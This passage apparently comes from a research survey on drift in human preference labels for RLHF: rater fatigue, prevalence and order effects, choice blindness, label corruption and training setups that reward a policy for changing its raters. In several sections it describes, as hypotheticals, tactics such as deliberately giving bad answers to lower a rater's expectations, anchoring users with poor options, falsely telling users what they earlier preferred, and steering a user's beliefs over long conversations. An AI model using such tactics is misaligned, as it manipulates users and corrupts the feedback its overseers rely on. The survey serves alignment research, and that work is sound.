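When items have right answers, psychologists can separate a changed standard from a change in skill or attention. They use two rates, the share of flawed answers that a rater flags (H) and the share of sound answers that the rater wrongly flags (F):

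d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the rater tells flawed answers from sound ones, and the criterion, c, measures how much evidence the rater needs before flagging an answer. A rater who flags 90% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones has d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. If the rates later become 70% and 2%, sensitivity has barely changed, but the criterion has risen to about 0.76, so the rater now needs more evidence. If they instead become 70% and 30%, the criterion is still 0, but sensitivity has fallen to 1.05, which looks more like fatigue.

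*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Tiredness could cause this, but so could a lower threshold for suspicion. To tell which, we would also need to know whether the radiologists caught more cancers in the late morning.

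Preferences usually have no right answer, so the main way to detect drift is with hidden repeats, in which a rater unknowingly labels the same item again later. A change in the mix of items can't explain a changed label on a repeat. But people may also change their answers because they never had a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two datasets of human feedback tended to go in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. A tendency for labels to change in one direction is therefore weak evidence of drift by itself, but it would be stronger evidence if it grew with the time between the two labels.

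### How much drift researchers have measured

Mou and colleagues looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into categories such as cats and trucks. They compared each person's accuracy on the first 100 images and the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for only 18 people, or 0.7%, and 9 of them had failed the dataset's attention checks. If everyone had been right 95% of the time throughout, chance would have produced about one such drop. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the declines.

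The researchers then chose three of the 18 as examples because their accuracy changed in distinct ways. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, another had a brief lapse and recovered, and the last improved before declining. These three show what drift can look like over a short job of 200 images, but not how common it is. The task measures accuracy on questions with right answers, so the declines probably reflect wandering attention more than new standards.

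A study with hidden repeats comes closer to measuring standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a turn of phrase that has become much more common in papers on language technology. Two of the researchers judged whether each of 1,000 uses annoyed them, working in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 of the early items appeared again later, disguised. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. These few changes show no sign of a consistent trend.

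But 80 repeats can reveal only large shifts when about one item in ten is annoying. They also test for drift within a batch, while the more suggestive changes came between sessions. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The first annotator's rate stayed at about 11.5% in both batches but rose to 17.9% in a later session with different items. This annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. In the same later session, the second annotator's rate fell to 5.0%. Because the two annotators' rates moved in opposite directions, averaging them would have hidden most of the change.

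Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes a much larger analysis of exam graders across several rounds of a testing program. Their grading of mathematics was fairly stable, but they became slightly more severe on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's final score was less than one point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points.

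That is less than 0.25% of the scale, but a final score combines many items, so opposite drifts partly cancel, and an individual grader could have drifted much more. Exams also have detailed scoring guides, while a rater asked "which answer is better?" has more room to change standards.

Drift must also be predictable for a policy to exploit it. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* reports that, in ratings of workers' performance, the same rater was always the most severe, but raters' severity followed no predictable pattern over time. If people who rate AI answers are similar, the stable differences between them would be easier for a policy to exploit than the changes in each person's severity.

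### What happens when errors become rare

As a policy improves, its raters see fewer errors. Experiments on rare events suggest that this alone could make raters stricter or more lenient, depending on the circumstances.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants. By the end, these participants were more likely to call shades blue that they had earlier judged not blue. People who kept seeing the same proportion of blue dots didn't change, so practice and boredom over 1,000 trials weren't enough to shift the standard.

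As blue dots became rarer, people called a wider range of dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about the change, told them to be consistent or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, people called a narrower range blue. People also broadened their standard for which faces were threatening as threatening faces became rarer. In a task closer to rating AI answers, people played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

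Research on visual search found the opposite. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, as they are for airport screeners and radiologists. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering the frequency of targets can raise the share of targets missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Most of the increase comes from a stricter criterion, because people demand more evidence before reporting a target. Their ability to tell targets from other things changes much less.

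Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared categorization with and without feedback after each answer. When targets became rare, people without feedback widened the category, while people with feedback became stricter. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep answering "no" without feedback start to doubt their idea of the target, while those who get feedback learn that "no" is nearly always right.

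The widening effect is less reliable than the strictness effect. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* replicated the widening, but with small effects. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Feedback made both groups stricter when the cells were rare, but without feedback neither group's criterion moved significantly. Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing, although the evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.04).

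Suppose raters mark whether each of a policy's answers contains an error, and the true error rate falls from 40% to 4%. Raters who get no feedback may begin to count small blemishes as errors. Approval would then rise less than quality, and training would push the policy to remove faults that raters used to ignore.

If the vendor regularly checks raters against known answers, the raters may start missing real errors. If their miss rate rose from 10% to 35% while bad answers fell from 40% to 4% of all answers, the bad answers that pass would still fall from 4% of all answers to 1.4%. But raters would catch each remaining error only 65% of the time, down from 90%, so training would do less to remove it. This would be especially worrying if the remaining errors were the serious ones.

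These predictions extrapolate considerably, because most of the experiments used images and none asked people to compare two AI answers. If raters start counting more things as errors, the effect on a comparison partly cancels when both answers have flaws, but it could still change the choice between a useful answer with a small flaw and a dull one without any. The vendor can also influence which way standards drift through the feedback it gives raters. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer, whereas rare targets usually make people too reluctant to report them.

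### Strain that many raters share

Drift affects a reward model more if many raters move in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose one cause of such shared drift. They hypothesize that raters strained by low pay, heavy workloads and disturbing material increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation.

They also work out how much of a shared shift would survive averaging. Let p₀ be the usual probability of preferring the validating answer, f the fraction of labels that strained raters give, and δ the amount by which strain raises the probability. The average over all labels is

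(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

More data doesn't remove the bias fδ, where f is the share of labels that come from strained raters and δ is how much strain raises their preference for the validating answer. If f is a fifth and δ is 15 percentage points, the average preference for that answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the validating answer a score advantage of about 0.12. After full training with a penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that began by giving the two answers equally often would give the validating one about 77% of the time.

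The bias can arise even if strained raters don't influence one another. But if they work for the same vendor in the same conditions, their labels are also correlated, and the dataset contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much evidence as 48 unrelated raters. Agreement checks wouldn't remove the bias, because raters who had all shifted together would still agree.

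The arithmetic is sound, but the values of f and δ are invented for illustration. Evidence of strain on raters comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and nobody has shown that this strain changed the preferences of people who compare AI answers. The central prediction is that raters favor validating answers more as they see more disturbing material, and testing it would require companies' private records on individual raters. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for changes in topic, model version and instructions. Even if models have become more validating, their developers may have chosen that tone deliberately.

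### Whether the drift depends on the policy

A policy can't steer drift that would have happened in the same way whatever it wrote. Most of the measured drift is of this kind. The CIFAR-10H workers labeled a fixed set of images, and the exam graders marked students' work. A policy also doesn't set raters' working conditions or choose the distressing prompts they see, although its answers could make such a prompt somewhat easier or harder to deal with.

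The effects of rarity depend on the policy, because its error rate determines how often raters see errors. The people who trained virtual dogs also judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. So part of a rater's standard probably depends on the policy's outputs, even if fatigue and practice don't.

A policy would often lose reward by exploiting the way raters' standards depend on how common errors are. To stop raters from treating small blemishes as errors, it would have to keep making obvious errors, which standard RLHF would train away. When feedback makes raters laxer about rare errors, the policy benefits simply by making fewer errors, which its developers want anyway.

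A policy's outputs can make up a large part of what raters see. The comparisons that OpenAI added for its last round of reward models came largely from two closely related policies, so labelers in that period had many chances to get used to patterns in those policies' outputs. Researchers could test whether this changed the labelers' judgments by randomly assigning raters to spend several weeks on the outputs of one of two policies, then giving everyone the same control comparisons. Both groups would have had similar practice and fatigue, so a difference between their judgments would show the policies' effect. Stiennon and colleagues tracked their labelers over time without a second group, so even a clear shift in their control rate would not have shown whether the policy caused it.

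## Anchoring, order effects and choice blindness in preference labels

A rater's standard can also shift within minutes, because each item affects how the rater judges the next. These quick effects are easier to measure than slow changes in standards, and a policy that writes some of the items might be able to cause them.

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value or item on a later judgment. With assimilation, people judge an item as closer to the previous one, so an average essay is rated higher after a brilliant one. With a contrast effect, they judge it as further from the previous one, so the same essay is rated lower. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) treats contrast as a form of anchoring because the earlier item is still the reference point.

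### How much the previous item matters

Some of the best evidence on order effects comes from interviews. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analyzed about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 for jobs at a consulting company. Candidates came in nearly random order, so strong candidates were no more likely to follow weak ones than strong ones. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017), crowd workers scored machine translations on a 100-point scale.

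| Judgment | After a favorable judgment of the previous item | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study grant interview | A yes is 6 points less likely (average 37%) | Radbruch and Schiprowski |
| Hiring interview | A yes is 13 points less likely (average 31%) | Radbruch and Schiprowski |
| Asylum case | Approval is up to 3.3 points less likely | Chen and colleagues |
| Baseball pitch | A strike call is 1.5 points less likely | Chen and colleagues |
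| Machine translation | The score rises by 0.03 standard deviations for each one in the previous score | Mathur and colleagues |

Some of the negative effects may come from the gambler's fallacy rather than contrast. A judge who has just approved a case may expect the next one to be weak, because two good cases in a row seem unlikely. This leads to much the same decisions as contrast. Chen and colleagues lean toward the gambler's fallacy because the quality of the previous case made no difference once they accounted for the previous decision. In the interviews, the previous candidate's quality still mattered after the same adjustment, which favors contrast. Under either explanation, raters would judge an answer more favorably after a poor one.

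The translation scores show assimilation, so in that task a poor answer would lower the next one's score. But Mathur and colleagues found a negative effect when other crowd workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. To benefit from these effects, a policy would have to learn their direction in a particular task.

Evidence on AI answers is thinner. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people score pairs of chatbot responses, presented one after the other as text or audio. The second response scored about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and scores didn't drift over the 20 pairs. When people reading text picked a winner, their two scores typically differed by 34 points, so a 2.6-point advantage would change the winner only in near-ties. The analysis had no term for the quality of the first response, so it measured the effect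 of position, not contrast.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who, after several highly subjective texts in a row, felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to score the next texts as less subjective. This may be a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, also found that annotators' judgments depended on item order.

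### How long the pull lasts

In the grant interviews, the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate in the sequence. The effect roughly halved when at least an hour separated two interviews, and it was close to zero from one day to the next. Elapsed time was only part of the reason, because an interview that had ended 45 to 90 minutes earlier had more influence if it was the latest one than if the evaluator had seen someone else since.

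Radbruch and Schiprowski explain this with a model of memory. In simplified form, an evaluator's judgment V of a candidate is

V = q + s(q − n)

Here q is the candidate's quality as the evaluator perceives it, and n is a benchmark, the average quality of the earlier candidates the evaluator recalls. Recent and similar candidates count for more in this average. The number s measures how strongly the benchmark affects the judgment. If s is 0.5, a candidate of quality 6 gets a 7 when the benchmark is 4, and a 5 when it is 8.

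Each new candidate dilutes the influence of earlier ones on the benchmark, so the previous candidate should matter less as the sequence goes on. The effect of a previous yes did fall, from about 10 percentage points early in the sequence to 3 near the end. The assimilation in the translation scores also shrank by about two thirds over 100 items. However, experience from earlier workshops didn't protect the interviewers from the effect, so it probably returns at the start of each session.

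A policy that wanted to use contrast would therefore have to place a poor answer shortly before the one it wanted to improve, with little in between. Pairwise comparisons make this harder still, because a benchmark that both responses share mostly cancels out, as a bad mood does. (The cancellation is incomplete in the full model, where s grows with the gap between candidate and benchmark.)

### Choice blindness

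Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has switched the outcome of your own choice. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes then showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with AI text. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic preference dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw the selected response alone on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, with a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants didn't report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected to any. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer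 to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu sorted the explanations by which response they described:

| Participant's explanation | Swaps | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response actually chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
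| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Only a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong response. People in the second row may have written from memory without rereading, and others may have noticed the swap without reporting it. The page also showed one response at a time, whereas professional labeling tools often keep both on screen.

The swap came after the choice, when an ordinary labeling platform would already have recorded the correct label, so the experiment doesn't show that any label changed. It does show that people often have only a weak sense of what they chose and why, which suggests that many of the preferences were weak too.

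Effects on later choices would matter more for exploitation. Wu cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about which face people had chosen affected their next choices. If that also happens with text, a rater who wrongly believes they preferred a certain kind of answer might start to prefer it. Wu's experiment did not test this, because participants made no second choice between the same responses.

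Replacing human raters with AI judges does not reliably avoid choice blindness. Wu told fifteen language models that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Much of the resistance came from models rereading the reasons they had given earlier in the conversation. When Wu removed those reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

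### What corrupted labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels it takes to degrade a reward model. Wu randomly reversed a share of the labels in 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the result and tested them on pairs with their original labels. Wu measured reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with 2 billion parameters took 32.6%.

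Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, fell much less. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are reversed, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. The fitted score gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.05, but A still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change.

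Developers can correct for a halved signal if every gap between scores halves, because policy training depends on scores divided by the penalty weight β, and halving β then gives the same policy. The small drop in accuracy is more serious than it looks. The smaller model started at only about 67%, where guessing gives 50%, so a 4.5-point drop removed about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

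Wu's last test depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. Each model trained on corrupted labels picked the response it ranked highest from up to 64 responses to a prompt, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The gain over a random pick shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The test selects among finished responses, so it doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained on the corrupted models' scores.

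### Why close calls matter most

The damage depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, reversing the small-gap labels changed which response scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-gap labels.

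One reason is that a reward model soon learns to predict clear cases and then adjusts very little to them, while close calls keep changing its parameters. The model also learns fine distinctions from close calls that it can't learn from clear cases. If the labels on all the close calls are reversed, it learns those distinctions backward, and little else in the data corrects it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a reversed label on a clear case should also cause a large adjustment.

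Context influences these same close calls the most. The umpires' bias more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, and a 2.6-point bonus for coming second matters only when two answers are almost tied. But Wu reversed every close call, whereas random context would tip some toward the better answer and some toward the worse. Something would have to push close calls consistently toward the worse answer to do as much damage as in Wu's test.

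### When the same person gives different answers

Ghafouri and colleagues measured annotators' inconsistency in two ways. First, they found pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

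In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 240 of 673 (36%). Some of these differences were reasonable, since the prompts in four of the seven pairs differed in how harmful they were. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the differences exceeded 30 points.

The claim about direction rests on another measure, calculated for PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of harm and computed

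inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a group / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore raised the average harm rating, as well as flipping the 18.6% of majority verdicts mentioned earlier. An appendix describes simulated panels of five, in which 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent did. It doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

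This measure has a serious weakness because prompts about the same type of harm can range from mild to severe. Someone who carefully tells them apart may count as inconsistent, while someone who rates them all near 100 counts as consistent. Filtering would then raise the harm ratings even if nobody's opinions were unstable. With small panels, some borderline verdicts would also flip by chance.

### Which parts of the context a policy controls

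These studies give good reason to think that labels depend on context, but none of them tested context supplied by a policy. Schedules set the order of interviews, Wu's web page made the swaps, and the people rating PluriHarms prompts saw no model answers. Whether a policy could exploit the same effects depends on which parts of the context it controls.

A policy doesn't control the previous item in the queue unless all the items come from that policy. Even then, deliberately making one item worse to help the next seems to lose more than it gains. Lowering one candidate's quality helped the next candidate only about a quarter as much as it hurt the first in the grant interviews, and about half as much in the hiring interviews. The estate agent benefits from showing the damp houses only because she doesn't care whether they sell.

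**The other response in the pair** often comes from the same policy, but the policy normally writes each response without seeing the other. If one response wins because the other is bad, the other loses, so the policy's total number of wins stays the same. If a different model wrote the other response, the policy has no influence over it.

A policy controls **the opening of its answer**, and people seem to give early information extra weight. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 participants saw an anchor either before or after the relevant information, then made numerical estimates. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first and 68% when it came last, so the early anchor biased them more. A chatbot could use this effect to make a suggestion more appealing by listing two poor ones first. Standard RLHF could reward the trick,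 because the reward model scores the whole answer at once. But the trick would work equally well on a rater who had seen nothing else that day, so by the shuffling test it exploits a fixed weakness.

A policy could most plausibly exploit these effects through the earlier turns of a conversation. It writes those turns itself, and the user has just read them and is still on the same subject, as in the interviews where contrast was strongest. A chatbot could also imitate Wu's swap by telling a user that they had earlier preferred something they hadn't. Whether training would reward either tactic depends on whether it credits an early turn for the ratings of later ones. PRISM might already contain evidence of how raters respond to earlier turns, because its participants rated the responses in their own conversations. Researchers could check whether a response scores higher after a poor one, using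 independent raters to judge the quality of both.

### Reducing order effects

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a different random order, which is easy to do. The crowd workers they studied had all seen the translations in the same order, so their errors were correlated. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one, and averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone who controlled the order could inflate a chosen system's score. Separate random orders turn the shared bias into noise that averages out, and prevent a policy from controlling what a rater sees next.

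Random order removes the bias only on average, though, and many preference pairs get only one label. Extra labels reduce the bias slowly. Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate that halving the effect on final decisions would take about ten interviews per candidate instead of three. In their simulation, keeping similar candidates apart cut the effect by about 40%. Warning evaluators about contrast made no detectable difference. Stronger financial incentives for accuracy reduced the loan officers' bias, but accuracy is hard to reward when there is no right answer.

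Repeating items can show how unstable labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. People may remember their earlier answers, which is why *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, didn't test human raters on reversed pairs. Remembering would tend to make people look more consistent than they are.

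With a small change, repeats could also test for exploitation. Researchers could show the same control pair to some raters after strong answers from a policy and to others after weak answers. Any difference in the labels would show how much the policy's outputs can shift the next judgment.

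## When training rewards a policy for changing its rater

A policy's outputs may shift what a rater likes, but training will reliably teach the policy to cause such shifts only if it rewards those shifts. Standard RLHF normally doesn't, because it scores each response separately. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out which training methods would reward a policy for influencing people.

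### A person whose state can change

In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward, and the rule that sets the reward never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. An action a in world state s now leads to a new world state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′, with probability

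T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same answer differently after their state has changed.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what happens to the person with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An influence incentive exists if every policy that is best for the training objective changes the course of θ. This broad definition counts both changes that the objective rewards and changes that are only a side effect of earning reward in some other way.

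In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But this also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. Its running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If leaving him alone scores 0, influencing Bob gives a higher total from the third step on.

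That result assumes that Bob's judgment at each step sets the reward for that step. The best policy can change if a different version of Bob does the scoring:

| Whose judgment sets the score | Closest way of training a chatbot | Best policy for Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob at each step, added up over three or more steps | Users rate every turn, and training maximizes the conversation's total | Convert him |
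| Bob at the end | Users rate the whole conversation once | Convert him, even in one step |
| Bob at the start | Developers freeze a reward model, then train on long conversations | Leave him alone |
| Bob at the current step only | Standard RLHF, one response at a time | Leave him alone |

These matches are approximate. They assume, for example, that the system can infer the person's state from the conversation. In practice, a reward model also blends the judgments of many people in different states.

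### How the horizon changes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of the Bob result. Suppose a person has two cognitive states, the change from one to the other is permanent, and each action's outcome is certain. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without changing the person, then every optimal policy will change the person when the horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost in making the change is limited, while the gain keeps growing. If the change loses C points in total and then gains g points per step, the gain exceeds the loss after more than C/g further steps.

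The theorem doesn't show that a long horizon always creates an incentive to change raters' expectations, because it assumes that changes are permanent. A rater's expectations fade as new experiences replace old ones. Bob doesn't satisfy the assumption either, because he returns to his old views whenever the system leaves him alone, though in his case the system still benefits from continuing to influence him.

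Shortening the horizon removes some incentives for influence. A policy trained over two steps can't discover a form of influence that takes five, and if influence lowers reward at first, the horizon may end before later rewards make up the loss. But some influence raises reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a misleading headline, which gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A recommender trained on the next click will choose the headline, while one trained over a longer period will learn to avoid it. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

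In another of their examples, influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them costs 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each time:

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
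| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

Lengthening training from 5 steps to 10 would create an incentive that lengthening it further to 20 would remove. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would have to know how people respond and how long the effects last.

### An illustration with a running expectation

The following example shows how a policy might benefit when a rater's expectations fade. The numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the example to real raters.

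Suppose each answer has a quality q between 0 and 1, and a rater scores it by how far it exceeds their current expectation, V. The score is q − V, which is the prediction error. The rater then changes V by a fraction α of that error, as in the basic update rule. Each score therefore equals the change in V divided by α, and the scores add up to

total score = (final V − starting V) / α

If α is constant, only the overall rise in V affects the total. If a policy lowers the rater's expectation with bad answers and then impresses them with good ones, the gains and losses cancel exactly once V returns to its starting value.

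The gains and losses don't cancel if the rater's expectations rise and fall at different rates. Suppose the rater's expectation, V, rises at a rate of 0.1 and falls at 0.3. The policy gains 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 points by raising V from 0.4 to 0.7, and loses 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 point by letting it fall back. Each cycle gains a net 2 points and takes about nine answers, seven good and two bad.

A policy that gave only perfect answers would earn less in the long run. Its total could never exceed 6 points, because V can rise only from 0.4 to 1. After 27 answers it would have about 5.65 points. A policy that had completed three cycles by then, including six deliberately bad answers, would have 6 points and could earn 2 more with each further cycle.

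With the rates reversed, raising V gains 1 point and lowering it loses 3, so each cycle loses 2 points overall. In gambling experiments, people's expectations usually seem to rise faster than they fall. If raters learned the same way, a policy would lose points by alternating between good and bad answers.

Even when cycling pays, training must add up scores over many answers to reward it. V is already set by the time the rater scores an answer, so a policy trained on one score at a time simply learns to give the best answer it can. Pairwise comparisons remove the gain altogether. If the rater compares answers A and B with the same expectation in mind, V cancels, as a bad mood would:

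(q_A − V) − (q_B − V) = q_A − q_B

### Conversations rated at the end

Training on whole conversations is the most direct way to reward a policy for changing a person. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up at the end of a ten-turn chat. A common training method gives every turn the same credit for that rating. If the second turn lowered the user's expectations, making the tenth seem impressive, training makes both turns more likely. The rating also reflects the user's judgment after the conversation has influenced them, so training doesn't account for how they would have judged the chat by their original standards.

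Carroll and colleagues point out that even standard RLHF on single responses resembles a conversation rated at the end, if each word counts as a step, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. Training can therefore reward flattery or an air of authority. By the shuffling test, though, such a response mostly exploits a fixed weakness in the rater.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) surveys methods that extend preference training from single responses to entire conversations. Because human conversations are expensive to collect, researchers often use a second language model as a simulated user. Whether training on whole conversations rewards a policy for influencing the user depends on how researchers define success.

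In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations, froze it, and then trained an agent through conversations with it. The reward depended on how well the agent did its task over the whole conversation. This kind of training rewards the agent for changing the user only if the change helps with the task. For instance, an agent might learn to get a vague customer to state their preferences, which most customers would probably welcome.

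Research on emotional support rewards changes in the user directly. Four methods that use simulated users illustrate the range of horizons:

| Method | What earns reward | How far ahead training looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *RLVER* (2025) | The simulated user's emotion score when the conversation ends | The whole conversation |
| *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) | Emotion scores over a set number of turns, with later ones discounted | Several turns |
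| *EIBench* (2026) | The final result, plus credit for turns that leave the user less upset or more willing to engage | The whole conversation, with extra credit for each turn |
| *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) | The user's next emotion, compared with the emotions that other possible replies would produce | One turn |

These systems are meant to influence users, and making a distressed person feel better is usually good. But a policy could find a way to raise the score without helping. Rewarding each improvement in mood, as *EIBench* does, would encourage something like the cycling in the illustration if a policy gained more from soothing a user than it lost by upsetting them. If gains and losses counted equally, they would add up to the overall change in mood, and upsetting the user first would gain nothing. The one-turn method avoids the problem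 because it compares replies to a user who is already in a given mood.

A policy trained against a simulated user learns how that simulation changes, and real people may change differently. Phan and colleagues report that the same agent, built on GPT-5.5, succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when each of three leading commercial models played the user. Simulators trained specifically for the role came within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users. A tactic that works on an unusually cooperative simulation could fail with an impatient customer.

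### Repeated rounds of labeling

In ordinary RLHF with several rounds of labeling, training doesn't reward a policy for changing its raters between rounds. Suppose the first policy writes long answers, and raters who read hundreds of them grow to like the length. The second reward model will then score long answers higher. But the first policy finished training before the raters changed, so the change didn't increase its reward. The second policy gets the higher scores regardless of how it affects raters afterward.

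The shift could still grow from round to round. If raters like long answers, a reward model trained on their labels favors long answers, the next policy writes longer ones, and raters get used to those as well. This can happen without an influence incentive, because each policy only does what the latest labels reward and the change in raters is a side effect.

The situation is different if the developers measure a later result. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to choose the response with the highest predicted chance that the user will still subscribe in a month. The chatbot chooses only its next response, but the prediction covers a month of further conversations. After the company deploys the chatbot and retrains the predictor on the results, the new predictions reflect what the improved chatbot does later in the month. A response that prepares the user for a later success now gets a higher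 score. The next version learns to choose such responses, and the process repeats.

Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is equivalent to a standard method of long-horizon reinforcement learning. If the predictions become accurate enough and the environment doesn't change for other reasons, the system eventually reaches the best long-term policy, including any influence that increases reward. They suggest treating the longest period its metrics cover as the system's horizon. Their example is YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Accurate predictions are hard to make in practice, and nobody has established how close real recommenders get to the long-term optimum.

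Whether training rewards a policy for changing its rater therefore depends on what each label measures. A thumbs-up for one answer gives the policy no credit for later answers, however many times the developers retrain, but a label that records whether the user came back does.

### Selection among competing models

Developers also choose which models to keep, and this can reward influence even when the training of each model doesn't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that could improve their scores by changing the data they would face later. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the system learns as though it weren't there, and revealed if the system learns to act on it. They showed that adding a round of selection on top of ordinary training can reveal a hidden incentive.

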